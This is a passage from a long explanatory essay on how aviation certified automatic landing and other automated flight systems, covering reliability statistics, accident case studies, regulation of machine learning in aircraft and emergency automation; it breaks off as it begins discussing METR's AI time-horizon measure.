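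The Trident's engineers knew much more than that because they had tested its parts and analysed how they could fail, which let them predict an accident rate far lower than they could observe. Ricky Butler and George Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), explained why this method works less well for software. Engineers can multiply the failure probabilities of separate hardware channels because the channels usually wear out at different times. But separately written programs may fail on the same inputs, so multiplying their failure probabilities can greatly overstate how safe the combination is.

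Without that multiplication, engineers have to test the whole system for an impractically long time. To show a failure rate below one in a billion hours at 95% confidence, they would need about 3 billion hours without a failure. With 1,000 copies running day and night, that would take more than 340 years.

In *Bootstrapping Confidence in Future Safety Based on Past Safe Operation* (2022), Peter Bishop, Andrey Povyakalo and Lorenzo Strigini asked the more modest question of whether a period of safe operation could justify a further limited period, which might then justify another. They wrote about self-driving cars, but the reasoning also applies to aircraft.

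In a simplified version of their argument, tests and analysis give engineers 90% confidence that a system will practically never cause an accident. For the remaining 10%, they assume a flaw of whatever severity makes the next period most dangerous. If S is the chance that the flawed system would have got through the past record without an accident, and N is its chance of getting through the next period:

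chance of an accident in the next period = 0.1 × S × (1 − N) ÷ (0.9 + 0.1 × S)

A severe flaw would probably have caused an accident already, so S is small. A slight flaw probably won't cause one in the next period, so N is close to 1. The worst case is a flaw of intermediate severity. If the next period is as long as the record so far, S and N are both about 0.49 in that case.

| Next period compared with the past record | Highest chance of an accident |
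|---|---|
| One-tenth as long | 0.4% |
| The same length | 2.6% |
| Ten times as long | 7.3% |

With no record, the highest chance is 10%, so a safe record helps most when the next period is short. But after 1,500 safe landings, a 2.6% risk over the next 1,500 is nearly 2 in 100,000 per landing, still about 175 times the Board's target.

The calculation also assumes that neither the system nor its conditions change. BEA changed both when it moved from two channels to three and from clear weather to fog. Fog has little effect on gyroscopes, servos or radio beams, so clear-weather landings were good evidence of how the equipment would perform in fog. But they were poor evidence of what would happen after a failure, because a pilot who could see the runway could take over. To apply the clear-weather record to fog, engineers had to count every disconnect that would have been dangerous in fog,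 even if the aircraft had landed safely.

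## Why certification depended on analyzable control laws and a bounded task

By 1967 engineers had made thousands of successful automatic landings, but Osder wrote that the industry still had no clear idea how to evaluate their safety and reliability. No airline could fly the 30 million landings needed to settle the question, so regulators accepted calculation instead. They could do so because an autopilot of the time followed a few fixed equations and landing depended on a few conditions that engineers could measure.

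### Stability margins

Suppose an autopilot levels the wings by rolling the jet back at 1 degree a second for every degree of bank error. The servo and the aircraft take time to respond, so each correction arrives half a second late:

roll rate = −K × bank error half a second earlier

Here K, the gain, is 1 per second. As with the slow servos of early autopilots, late corrections can make the wings rock from side to side. Whether the rocking dies out or grows depends on the gain:

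highest stable gain = π ÷ (2 × delay) = 3.14 ÷ (2 × 0.5) ≈ 3.1 per second

The gain could therefore be about three times as high before the rocking became permanent. Engineers call this factor the gain margin, and a common minimum is 2. They also calculate how much extra delay the loop can tolerate. With a gain of 1, the total delay could reach 1.57 seconds, about a second longer than the current delay.

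The margin covers errors in what the engineers know about the aircraft. If the ailerons turn out to be 30% more effective than the wind tunnel predicted, the actual gain is 1.3. If cold oil also slows the servo and lengthens the delay to 0.6 seconds, the highest stable gain falls to 2.6, which still leaves a margin of 2.

Engineers repeat the calculation for different weights, speeds and flap settings. The equations don't change between cases, and the margin usually changes gradually, so a limited number of calculations can cover conditions that nobody has flown. But the calculation assumes the servo can move as far and as fast as the autopilot commands, which isn't true in a violent upset.

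Fixed equations also make failures easier to predict. If the gyroscope that measures roll rate stops working, the autopilot loses one term of its aileron equation, and engineers can recalculate the aircraft's motion without that term. They can also calculate the effect of a signal that sticks or jumps to its maximum, then add each failure to the fault tree.

### Simulating the landing

A stable, fault-free landing system can still miss the runway in a bad combination of wind and beam error, so manufacturers have to show how accurately it lands.

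The European rules for this are in EASA's *Certification Specifications and Acceptable Means of Compliance for All-weather Operations (CS-AWO)* (2022). American manufacturers used the FAA's advisory circular AC 120-28D, *Criteria for Approval of Category III Weather Minima* (1999), until the agency cancelled it on 20 May 2026. The FAA derived its current guidance on the equipment, AC 20-191, *Airworthiness Approval of Airborne Systems used for Takeoff, Precision Approach, Landing*, from that circular. Advisory circulars aren't law, so manufacturers may propose another method.

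Both agencies expect a simulation backed by flight tests. The simulation combines the control laws with a model of the aircraft and lands it thousands of times. For each landing, a computer picks a weight, centre of gravity, approach speed, wind, turbulence and beam error, choosing common values more often than extreme ones. The simulation also varies the equipment's settings within their tolerances, which would have helped with the VC10, whose flare worked on one aircraft but made another float.

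The touchdown limits in the table come from EASA's *CS AWO.A.ALS.106 Performance demonstration* (2022). The FAA uses the same average values. The last column applies when one condition, such as landing weight, stays at its worst permitted value while the others vary. If that condition is the wind, EASA instead adjusts the values in the average column according to how often such winds are reported.

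| Outcome | Highest acceptable chance, on average | With one condition at its worst (EASA) |
|---|---|---|
| Touching down less than 200 ft past the start of the runway | 1 in a million | 1 in 100,000 |
| Touching down more than 2,700 ft past it | 1 in a million | 1 in 100,000, measured at 3,000 ft |
| Outer wheels more than 70 ft from the centreline of a 150-ft runway | 1 in a million | 1 in 100,000 |
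| Reaching the load limit of the structure | 1 in a million | 1 in 100,000 |
| A wingtip or engine touching the ground before the wheels | 1 in 10 million | 1 in a million |

Landing outside these limits doesn't always cause an accident. A jet that touches down 2,800 feet along a long runway will usually stop safely, so a one-in-a-million chance of landing that far along is compatible with a target of one fatal accident in ten million landings.

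The sideways limit is demanding. A jet whose outer wheels are 12 feet from its own centreline can land at most 58 feet to either side of the runway's centreline. If its errors follow a normal distribution centred on the runway, their standard deviation can't exceed about 12 feet. The errors Taylor recorded at Woodbridge in the 1940s had a standard deviation of about 71 feet.

Engineers need about 3 million simulated landings without a miss to show, by counting alone, that the chance of a miss is no more than one in a million. With fewer landings, they fit a curve to the results and extrapolate, so they have to justify the shape of the curve far from the centre, where they have the least data.

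Flight tests check whether the simulation is right. EASA notes that manufacturers have typically flown about 100 landings, which is too few to reveal a one-in-a-million event but enough to measure the standard deviation of the aircraft's sideways position to within about 14%. If the simulation predicts a standard deviation of 12 feet and the aircraft's is actually 15, the tests will probably detect the difference. At 15 feet, the chance of exceeding the sideways limit is about 1 in 9,000, more than 100 times what the agencies accept.

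Manufacturers also test particular hazards. The FAA wants them to examine a runway with a 0.8% slope, a steep hill just before the runway, and a 20-foot sea wall 200 feet short of it. As the jet crosses the wall, the radio altimeter's reading suddenly drops by 20 feet, even though the jet isn't descending any faster.

The agencies limit how far a manufacturer can extrapolate from flight tests. To gain approval for airports at 8,000 feet, where the air is thinner, the manufacturer can fly 10 to 15 landings at 5,000 feet and simulate the rest. For airports at 11,000 feet, it has to fly test landings at that elevation. EASA also expects test landings in the strongest steady wind for which the manufacturer seeks approval. If that wind doesn't occur during testing, four landings in at least 80% of it may be enough, provided they match the simulation and show that the system has control to spare.

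The safety calculation for failures is separate. For a fail-operational system, the FAA counts exposure from 200 feet to touchdown, and manufacturers must also account for hidden faults already present. They can't offset a high failure rate by arguing that crews seldom use the system.

### Software and DO-178

Around 1980, airliner manufacturers began replacing the analogue circuits in autopilots with digital computers. The control laws could stay the same, so engineers could still calculate the stability margins, with an allowance for the computer's delay. But they also had to show that the program carried out those laws correctly.

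If an analogue circuit works properly in 10 and 20 knots of wind, it will probably work in 15. But a program may contain a faulty instruction that runs only at exactly 15. Software also doesn't wear out, and every copy of a program contains the same mistakes, so engineers can't estimate a failure rate by running many copies and waiting for some to break.

The American standards body RTCA published DO-178, its guidance on airborne software, in 1982. The current version, DO-178C, dates from 2011. It sorts software into five levels by the worst effect a failure could have. Level A covers software whose failure could contribute to a catastrophe, such as the software that lands an airliner in thick fog. Level E covers software whose failure would have no effect on safety.

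The higher the level, the more evidence the developer has to produce. At level A, engineers write requirements for the program, trace each one to the code that carries it out, and test it. They also trace the code back to the requirements to find instructions that no requirement covers. Someone other than the author checks much of the work.

They then measure how much of the program the tests have exercised. Suppose a program starts the flare if the jet is below 50 feet and at least one of two altimeters is working. Those three conditions, each true or false, have eight combinations. Level A requires tests showing that each condition can change the outcome by itself, and four well-chosen tests are enough. A decision with ten conditions has 1,024 combinations, but 11 tests may be enough.

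In the safety assessment, engineers calculate failure rates for the hardware, but DO-178 doesn't assign one to software that meets the standard. Engineers rely on the development process to control mistakes in the software. Nobody has measured how much each part of that process reduces the risk, so regulators rely on engineering judgement and on the good record of software developed this way.

The process also doesn't show that the requirements are right. The MCAS software on the 737 MAX moved the stabilizer when a single sensor showed a high angle of attack, as Boeing had specified.

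### The X-15's self-adaptive controls

Some aircraft flew with controllers that were harder to analyse. The X-15 rocket plane climbed from dense air almost into space, where its control surfaces had almost no air to push against. A gain that suited one part of the flight was far too high or too low for another. Designers often use a schedule, a table of gains for different speeds and heights, and check the margins for each entry.

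Honeywell's MH-96, fitted to the third X-15, adjusted its own gain in flight. It compared the aircraft's response with that of an ideal aircraft and raised the gain to make the two match. When the gain approached the limit of stability, the control surfaces began a small, rapid oscillation, which the MH-96 detected and countered by lowering the gain slightly. This design effectively kept the gain margin close to 1.

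The third X-15 completed 64 flights with the system. On its next flight, on 15 November 1967, an electrical disturbance interfered with the controls during the climb. Near the top, at 266,000 feet, the aircraft drifted off its heading, and the pilot, Michael Adams, apparently misread an instrument and turned the aircraft further off. The aircraft went into a spin at about five times the speed of sound.

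The aircraft came out of the spin at about 118,000 feet, diving steeply. The MH-96 then began pitching the nose up and down. The servos were already moving as fast as they could, and the system failed to lower the gain enough to stop the oscillation. The forces broke the aircraft apart at about 60,000 feet, killing Adams.

The MH-96 didn't start the accident, but it may have removed the last chance of recovery. The earlier flights were little evidence against such a failure, since by the formula used for the Trident, 64 safe flights are compatible with an accident rate as high as 1 in 21. The oscillation also arose when the servos could no longer follow their commands, a condition in which simple stability calculations don't work.

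### A neural network in an F-15

NASA tried a different kind of adaptive control in the 2000s. Its Intelligent Flight Control System used a neural network, a program that combines its inputs using many adjustable numbers called weights. NASA installed it in a modified F-15 fighter to test whether it could help a pilot control a damaged aircraft. In flight, the program compared the aircraft's response with the intended one and adjusted the weights to reduce the difference.

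In one series of tests, the engineers froze one half of the F-15's horizontal tail to simulate a failure. John Bosworth and Peggy Williams-Hayes reported in 2007 that the aircraft generally responded better in pitch when the network was adapting. But adaptation also created a problem in roll, where the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's response tended to reinforce each other and cause an oscillation.

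NASA could accept this in a research aircraft because the pilots were flying high enough to recover and could disengage the network and return to the conventional controls. An airliner flaring in fog does not have these safeguards.

### Checking a neural network for collision avoidance

A neural network is easier to analyse if it stops changing. ACAS X, a family of systems that warn aircraft about possible collisions, led to one of the best-known attempts to analyse such a network. Its designers used a computer to work out in advance the best instruction for each situation, allowing for uncertainty about what the other aircraft will do, and stored the results in large tables. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (July 2024) classifies this method as machine learning, but the finished tables don't change and engineers can inspect any entry.

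The tables for an early drone version, ACAS Xu, took up about 2 gigabytes, which was too much for some avionics. Researchers at Stanford and elsewhere trained 45 small neural networks to give nearly the same answers in less than 3 megabytes. Each network took five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading and the speeds of both aircraft. It scored five instructions, from "clear of conflict" to a strong left or right turn.

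The compression introduced a new risk, because a network that matched the table at every stored point might still give a strange answer between two of them. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues described Reluplex, a program that can prove a statement about a network's output for every input in a given range. For example, it can check whether a network ever advises a turn when the other aircraft is far away.

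Each network had 300 artificial neurons, each of which either passes its signal on or outputs zero. This gives 2³⁰⁰ on-off patterns, or about 10⁹⁰, far too many to check one by one. Reluplex ruled out large groups of patterns at once. It proved several properties, although some checks took hours and others didn't finish. It also found an input for which one network gave an instruction it shouldn't have.

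So engineers can prove something about a control law even if it is too complex to read. But these networks were small and fixed, with only five inputs, and the researchers could define each property in numbers. They proved that the networks would give certain instructions in certain situations, but not that those instructions would prevent collisions, which still depended on the assumptions behind the original tables.

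### Rules for machine learning

Most machine learning being developed for aircraft is harder to specify. A program that finds a runway in a camera image takes millions of pixels as input, and nobody can write an equation for what a runway looks like in every light.

The FAA says in its roadmap that the industry has no method for assuring the safety of such systems. In ordinary software, an engineer can trace a requirement to particular lines of code. In a neural network, the behaviour comes from thousands of weights, none of which corresponds to a requirement. Engineers may also be unable to list the ways the network could go wrong, which would prevent them from completing the usual failure analysis. The agency suggests extensive stress testing, but stress tests alone would provide too little data, as test landings do.

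The FAA separates "learned" systems, which engineers train and then freeze, from "learning" systems, which keep changing in use. It expects existing regulations to be adequate for learned systems, with new methods of showing compliance, and treats learning systems as a research topic. It wants companies to start with small drones, experimental aircraft and functions whose failure would have minor effects, then use that experience to move to more critical ones. For now, it agrees with companies on the evidence for each project. In 2024, it thought methods for the most critical learned systems might be possible in three to five years.

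EASA has gone further towards general rules. Aviation Today (2021) reported the agency's proposal for "learning assurance", which shifts much of the scrutiny from the code to the data. The developer has to show that the training data represent the conditions the system will meet, and that the system performs well on data not used in training. EASA has since developed the idea in a series of concept papers. The March 2024 paper covered systems that assist people or act under their oversight. The June 2026 consultation draft adds automation with little or no human intervention, and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward (EASA, 2026).

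The formal rules are at an earlier stage. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, partly to meet the European Union's AI Act. A second proposal, planned for 2026, was to apply them to each area of aviation (Bailey, 2025, *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*). In a paper for a conference of aviation regulators in September 2026, EASA (2026) still described the 2025 specifications as a proposal.

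Manufacturers will probably rely more directly on an industry standard, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE began work on it in 2019. In their first joint report, they concluded that existing standards weren't adequate for certifying AI in safety-critical systems, according to Warwick's *Standards Developers Identify Concerns, Next Steps For Certifying AI*. When they presented the draft in *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), it had already drawn about 1,800 comments, and the committee hoped to publish it in June 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December.

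| Text | Status in autumn 2026 | What it covers | What it leaves out or defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAA roadmap | Published July 2024, not binding | Learned systems, starting with low-risk uses | Systems that keep learning in use |
| EASA rule proposal | Proposed November 2025 | General specifications for trustworthy AI | Detailed rules for each area of aviation |
| EASA concept paper, third issue | Draft of June 2026, not binding | Adds reinforcement learning and advanced automation | Binding rules |
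| ARP6983/ED-324 | Draft | Systems trained on labelled examples and then frozen, up to level C | Levels A and B, reinforcement learning, learning in use |

Level C is for functions whose failure would be serious but not hazardous or catastrophic. Under the draft standard, a manufacturer could certify a neural network that helps a crew find the runway, if a failure would only add to the crew's work, but not one that lands an airliner in thick fog.

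### Whether the rules keep out safer systems

These limits could lead to avoidable deaths if they keep out a learned system that is safer than what it would replace. *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) gives seeing in poor visibility as an example of a problem that conventional engineering can't readily solve. EASA accepts that some AI could improve safety in ways that conventional methods can't. The FAA acknowledges that uncertainty about which methods are acceptable hinders adoption, and that demanding too much of low-risk projects would prevent the industry from gaining experience.

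Suppose a certain type of accident happens ten times in ten million flights, and a learned system would prevent nine of them but cause one new accident. Airlines that used it would have two accidents instead of ten, but a regulator that required a traceable design would reject it.

The weak point in this argument is that it assumes the numbers are known. Before the system enters service, nobody has seen it prevent nine accidents or cause one, and a rate of one in ten million flights is too low to measure in a trial. The designers would have to predict that rate, which they can't yet do convincingly for a large neural network.

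But regulators already accept human pilots, whom nobody can analyse in this way. For a new head-up display that guides a pilot through a landing by hand, the FAA typically wants at least 1,000 simulated landings and 100 real ones, flown by pilots with different levels of experience. Even with no failures, 1,000 landings can only rule out a failure rate above about 3 in 1,000. The FAA can accept that limit partly because pilots have licences, training and a long record, and because their mistakes are fairly familiar. A new neural network has none of these, and it may fail in ways that no pilot would.

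Engineers are also studying runtime assurance, in which a simple monitor checks the learned system's commands and switches to a conventional backup if they become unsafe. The regulator needs strong proof only for the monitor, the switch and the backup. The FAA asks why a backup that is guaranteed to be safe shouldn't fly the aircraft all the time. One answer is that a safe backup may not be useful. If it abandoned every approach and climbed away, it would protect a jet at 300 feet but never land. At 20 feet in fog, the backup would have to be able to land the aircraft itself, so the manufacturer would still need to certify a conventional landing system.

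## Automatic authority in aircraft after Category III landing

By 1975 an automatic system could land a Trident in fog too thick for its pilots to land by hand. Automatic systems gained more authority after that, mainly in emergencies, when they may block a pilot's command or act without one for a few seconds or minutes. They gained much less in routine flying. Airlines dropped the flight engineer from most new jets in the 1980s, and large airliners have flown with at least two pilots ever since.

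### Limits on what the pilot can command

The Airbus A320, which entered service in 1988, has computers between the pilot's sidestick and the control surfaces, as the F-16 does. The computers apply limits known as envelope protection. With the flaps up, they limit the aircraft to 2.5 g however hard the pilot pulls back on the stick, and they keep the wing from stalling. Holding the stick fully sideways banks the aircraft to 67 degrees, about the angle at which a level turn requires 2.5 g.

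Boeing chose softer limits for the 777, which entered service in 1995. If the bank passes 35 degrees, the control wheel pushes back towards level, and near a stall the pilot has to pull much harder than usual. The pilot can still exceed either limit by applying enough force.

Airbus argues that a pilot who suddenly sees a mountain can pull the stick fully back at once, without having to judge how close the aircraft is to a stall. Supporters of Boeing's approach reply that a pilot may have to exceed a limit to save the aircraft. In 1985 the crew of a China Airlines 747 pulled about 5 g, twice the design limit, to recover from a six-mile dive over the Pacific, and everyone survived. But envelope protection might have prevented the dive. Accident rates don't show which approach is safer, because the two makers' aircraft differ in many other ways.

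Bad sensor data can make an automatic protection dangerous. In October 2008 a Qantas A330 off Western Australia pitched down twice without a command from its pilots, injuring more than 100 people. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau found that one of three air data units had sent false spikes in the angle of attack. The flight control computers ignored a single spike by holding the last good value for 1.2 seconds, but a second spike just as that period ended could get through. The computers then lowered the nose to prevent a stall that wasn't happening, even though the other two units were working correctly.

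### Turkish Airlines flight 1951

Other cockpit functions also used equipment introduced for automatic landing. On 25 February 2009 a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737-800 was approaching Amsterdam at nearly 2,000 feet when its left radio altimeter read −8 feet. According to the Dutch Safety Board's investigation, the autothrottle closed the throttles as it would in a landing flare.

The crew was using the right-hand autopilot, which took its height from the right-hand altimeter. That altimeter was working, so the autopilot kept following the descent beam and raised the nose as the jet slowed. The fault was harder to notice because the jet had joined the beam from above, where low thrust is normal. By the time a stall warning shook the control column at about 460 feet, the speed had fallen from the selected 144 knots to about 107. The first officer pushed the throttles forward, but the autothrottle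 closed them again. The jet stalled and hit a field short of the runway, killing nine of the 135 people on board.

The aircraft had two altimeters, but the autothrottle used the left one unless that altimeter flagged its own reading as invalid, and it had not. Comparing the two readings would have exposed an error of almost 2,000 feet. Landing systems for fog make that comparison, but for ordinary approaches the designers relied on the pilots to notice the speed falling. The same fault had occurred twice in the aircraft's previous eight landings, and both times the crew had added thrust by hand.

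### Automatic response to collision warnings

An airliner's traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS) exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft. If two jets are converging, it tells one crew to climb and the other to descend. At first, pilots flew these manoeuvres by hand. In July 2002, over Überlingen in Germany, TCAS told a Russian crew to climb while a controller told them to descend. They descended and hit a cargo jet whose crew was following a TCAS instruction to descend, and 71 people died.

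Airbus later developed an autopilot mode that flies the TCAS manoeuvre, and EASA approved it on the A380 in 2009. TCAS is designed on the assumption that a pilot responds within five seconds. At the usual climb rate of 1,500 feet a minute, each further second of delay reduces separation by 25 feet. Pilots can still disconnect the autopilot and fly the manoeuvre themselves.

Airline pilots generally still have to respond to terrain warnings themselves. Flight Safety Foundation (2008) described a concept for automatic recovery that would wait at least six to nine seconds after the "pull up" alarm before acting. The engineers wanted false activations to be extremely rare, because an unexpected climb near an airport could itself be dangerous.

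### How the F-16 decides to pull up

Fighter pilots often fly undamaged aircraft into the ground because they have lost consciousness, become disoriented or concentrated on a target. Warnings didn't solve the problem, partly because an unconscious pilot can't respond to them. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design for Pre-Block 40 F-16 Configurations* (Griffin, Turner and colleagues, 2012) explains that a warning also has to come early enough for the pilot to react, so it often sounds when nothing is wrong and pilots learn to ignore it.

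The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) began on a research F-16 in the 1980s with a radio altimeter, which couldn't detect a hill ahead. In 1992 engineers replaced this with a digital terrain map and the aircraft's measured position. The system entered service in 2014. In the version that Griffin and colleagues described, it repeats four steps throughout the flight:

1. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled its wings level and pulled up at 5 g.
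2. It scans a fan-shaped area of the map ahead, which bends into a turn, and divides it into strips across the flight path.
3. It takes the highest point in each strip to make a profile of the ground.
4. If the predicted recovery path touches this profile, it starts the recovery.

Its designers ranked three rules: the system must do no harm, must not interfere with the mission, and must prevent collisions. If preventing a collision might break either of the first two rules, the system stays inactive. Monitors in the flight control computers also check the navigation and map equipment, which isn't duplicated, before allowing a recovery.

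To find out what pilots would regard as interference, testers had them dive towards terrain and pull up at their own comfort limit. The pilots rated their anxiety so the testers could discard recoveries made earlier or later than intended. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) wrote in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* that measuring this limit in time instead of height was new. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, pilots wanted at least about 1.5 seconds to spare, so the designers set the system to act with 0.25 to 0.8 seconds left.

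An F-16 diving at 30 degrees and 450 knots with its wings level loses 380 feet of height every second, and a 5 g recovery takes about 590 feet.

| Who starts the recovery | Time to spare | Height above the ground |
|---|---|---|
| A pilot at the comfort limit | 1.5 seconds | 1,160 ft |
| Auto GCAS, earliest | 0.8 seconds | 890 ft |
| Auto GCAS, latest | 0.25 seconds | 690 ft |

A conscious pilot who has seen the ground will therefore almost always pull up before the system does. When Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots, they gave its lack of false alarms as their main reason for trusting it. But a pilot quoted by Fighter Sweep, a military aviation site, counted three unnecessary recoveries in 1,000 hours in one squadron, and reported many early complaints from pilots firing at ground targets.

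Letting pilots override the system raised a difficulty like the one in automatic landing. *Increasing implementation of Auto Ground Collision Avoidance Systems*, a page from NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, says the test team at first let pilots override every recovery. The team changed its mind after finding that a slight push the wrong way could carry the aircraft below the minimum height. The system in service does have an override, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, and pilots can help the system by pulling harder than 5 g.

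Air Combat Command described one recovery in which a student had lost consciousness in a turn of more than 8 g. His F-16 was less than four seconds from the ground when the system rolled it upright and made it climb. After a recovery in July 2020, AFRL, the US Air Force's research laboratory, credited the system with saving 10 aircraft and 11 pilots. Lockheed Martin's later, undated count is 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Both organisations helped develop the system, so they have an interest in a high count. But few of these pilots could have saved themselves with less than a second to spare.

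### Comparing the system with a likely crash

The Trident's landing system had to be almost perfect because without it the crew would have flown to another airport. An F-16 with an unconscious pilot has no such alternative, so an automatic recovery system that worked only half the time would still save lives.

In *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification* (2024), LeClair, Stone and Winiecki applied this reasoning to light aircraft. Their report, which the FAA sponsored but didn't adopt as policy, borrows a measure from TCAS:

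risk ratio = collisions with the system ÷ collisions without it

Collisions that happen with the system in use include those it can't prevent, those it tries and fails to prevent, and those it causes. A ratio below 1 means the system makes flying safer. It acts only when there appears to be an emergency, but it is on for the whole flight, so a false alarm can make it act when nothing is wrong.

The result depends heavily on how dangerous the flying was to begin with. Suppose the same system prevents 90% of crashes into terrain and causes one crash in ten million hours, in two imaginary fleets:

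| Crashes per million hours | Light aircraft | Airliners |
|---|---|---|
| Without the system | 1 | 0.01 |
| Not prevented | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Caused by the system | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Total with the system | 0.2 | 0.101 |
| Risk ratio | 0.2 | about 10 |

The system would prevent four out of five such crashes in light aircraft but make them ten times as common in airliners. This may help explain why automatic terrain recovery reached fighters first.

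For TCAS, the FAA accepts a false instruction once in 10,000 flight hours near airports and once in 100,000 en route. It classes an incorrect instruction as hazardous, and it normally expects hazardous failures on a large aircraft to occur less than once in ten million hours. LeClair and colleagues proposed the same limits as for TCAS for false Auto GCAS recoveries that create a danger of collision. They also wanted the system to succeed more often than an average pilot would with the same time left. Their experimental version flew for only 61 hours, too few to rule out a serious fault once in 20 hours, and the tests found critical deficiencies in its software.

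### Emergency landing for an incapacitated pilot

The same reasoning underlies Garmin's Autoland, which is for small aircraft with one pilot. A passenger can press a button to activate it, or it can activate itself if the pilot stops responding. It then takes control, chooses an airport, tells controllers what it is doing and lands, as AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Safely Lands King Air After Pilot Incapacitation* described. It chooses the airport based on distance, fuel, weather, terrain and runway length. After landing, it brakes to a stop and shuts down the engine. Autoland has authority over more tasks than the Trident's system had, but only in an emergency. The Trident's crew chose the airport and flew the aircraft to the approach.

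The FAA first certified Autoland in 2020, on the Piper M600, a single-engined turboprop. LeClair and colleagues treated it as a precedent for certifying emergency equipment with less redundancy than a normal autopilot would need. No airline could use a system in fog that crashed in one landing out of a hundred, but the same system would give passengers who can't fly a 99% chance of survival when they would otherwise probably crash.

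Its first reported use in a real emergency came on 20 December 2025, when a Beechcraft King Air B200 landed itself near Denver. Early reports, including AVweb's, said the pilot was incapacitated, probably repeating the system's automatic radio message. In a statement quoted in ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025), the FAA said only that the pilot lost communication with controllers and that the emergency system activated. *King Air B200 Lands After Garmin Autoland Activation* (Thurber, 2025) reports that Garmin confirmed the activation and the landing.

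The cabin suddenly lost pressure after the aircraft left Aspen. The pilots put on oxygen masks and chose to leave Autoland engaged, according to heise online's *Garmin Autoland lands King Air autonomously in emergency for the first time*. Aviation A2Z's *Garmin Autoland Lands Plane But Pilots Were Not Incapacitated* (2025) reported the operator's statement that both pilots had remained conscious and capable.

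The landing showed that Autoland could work outside a test, but the pilots could probably have landed the aircraft themselves, so it wasn't a clear rescue. It is also very weak evidence of reliability because it is a single success, like the C-54's Atlantic crossing in 1947.

### Why landing without a visibility limit stalled

By the 1980s, the remaining obstacles to landing in zero visibility were mostly on the ground. The FAA's lowest visibility limit for landing is still 300 feet, about what crews need to taxi by eye. In thicker fog, fire engines would also struggle to find an aircraft in an emergency. An airport could install guidance for both aircraft and fire engines, but fog that thick is rare, and arrivals in it are spaced so far apart that an airline would gain few extra flights.

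### One pilot in the cockpit

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly alone for two hours or more during the cruise while the other sleeps, a more limited change than removing a pilot from the whole flight. They argue that cockpits already have enough automation for this, and that new equipment and procedures could meet the other requirements. Long-haul flights, which now carry three or four pilots so they can take turns resting, might then need fewer. Pilots already fly alone for short periods, when a colleague visits the toilet or takes a nap of up to 45 minutes.

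EASA commissioned a study of letting one pilot sleep while the other flies. *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) identifies the main technical problem as what happens if the pilot who is awake falls ill. A simulation study had suggested that a colleague would notice in about 90 seconds on average. Cameras, eye trackers and heart monitors weren't yet as dependable, because a colleague can also notice sweating or an odd command and ask what is wrong. The sleeping pilot might then need up to 35 minutes to become fully alert. In those 36 minutes or so, a jet at 450 knots flies about 270 nautical miles, and its automation would have to cope with anything that happened.

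The second pilot also catches mistakes. In one simulator test, a pilot flying alone chose the wrong airport for a diversion, and the crew corrected this only after the resting pilot returned. The lone pilot would also have to stay strapped in, but healthy pilots go to the toilet about every two hours on average.

EASA concluded in June 2025 that there was not enough evidence to show that flying with one pilot on duty in current cockpits was as safe as flying with two. It did not find the practice unsafe, and manufacturers had not given the researchers details of some planned systems. EASA now wants to develop a "smart cockpit" and gather evidence from it on flights with two pilots before considering smaller crews.

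The economic case was also weak. Rutten and colleagues found that most operating costs wouldn't change, while airlines would have to pay for training and more automation. They expected savings only if regulators also relaxed the limits on pilots' working hours, and found no sign of such a change.

Pilots' unions oppose the idea. A union text published in Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now* welcomed the result and said safety "cannot be compromised for commercial convenience". Unions have jobs to protect, and many fought the removal of the flight engineer, which a US presidential task force judged safe in 1981. But the simulator test supports their argument about cross-checking. AFM.aero's *European regulator halts single-pilot certification efforts amid safety and technology concerns* (2025) linked the pause to union opposition, but EASA gave only safety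 reasons.

Passengers' reluctance is another obstacle, at least to removing both pilots. When the bank UBS surveyed about 8,000 people in 2017, 54% said they were unlikely to take a flight without a pilot, and 17% said they probably would. An Airbus A350 has already taxied, taken off and landed itself while two pilots kept their hands near the controls, as FLYER noted, but no airline has permission to fly passengers that way.

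### Uncrewed cargo aircraft

Cargo flights have no passengers to reassure, and the pilot accounts for a large share of the cost of flying a small aircraft. In November 2023 the American company Reliable Robotics flew a Cessna Caravan, a single-engined aircraft often used for parcels, with nobody on board and a remote pilot supervising. In March 2024 China's regulator certified AutoFlight's uncrewed cargo aircraft, which weighs about two tonnes.

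Large freighters are harder to fly without pilots. They share busy airspace with passenger jets, and a crash could kill many people on the ground. With nobody on board, other equipment has to spot traffic that a pilot would see, and the aircraft has to stay safe if its radio link fails. An F-16 system for avoiding mid-air collisions, which AFRL had flight-tested successfully in 2017, also lacked a suitable data link. A long-haul freighter spreads its pilots' pay over perhaps 100 tonnes of cargo, so removing them saves less per tonne than it would on a smaller aircraft. In late 2026, airlines' jet freighters still fly with at least two pilots.

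## How fast AI capability and the authority given to AI are growing

BLEU demonstrated its complete landing system in July 1950, and the Trident gained Category IIIA approval 22 years later. British Airways then flew Tridents with the same basic three-channel design until it retired them in 1985. Engineers and pilots had years to learn the system's faults, and what they learned continued to apply.

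AI developers replace their leading models every few months. Several organisations measure how capable the new models are, but there are fewer measurements of how much people let them do.

### What a time horizon measures

The best-known measure of AI capability over time comes from METR, a non-profit organisation in California that tests AI models. METR assembled 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and estimated how long each would take a skilled person, usually by timing people who did it. AI agents, which are models equipped with tools so that they can work through many steps, attempt each task several times. METR then fits a curve to each model's results:

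chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ time horizon)^slope)

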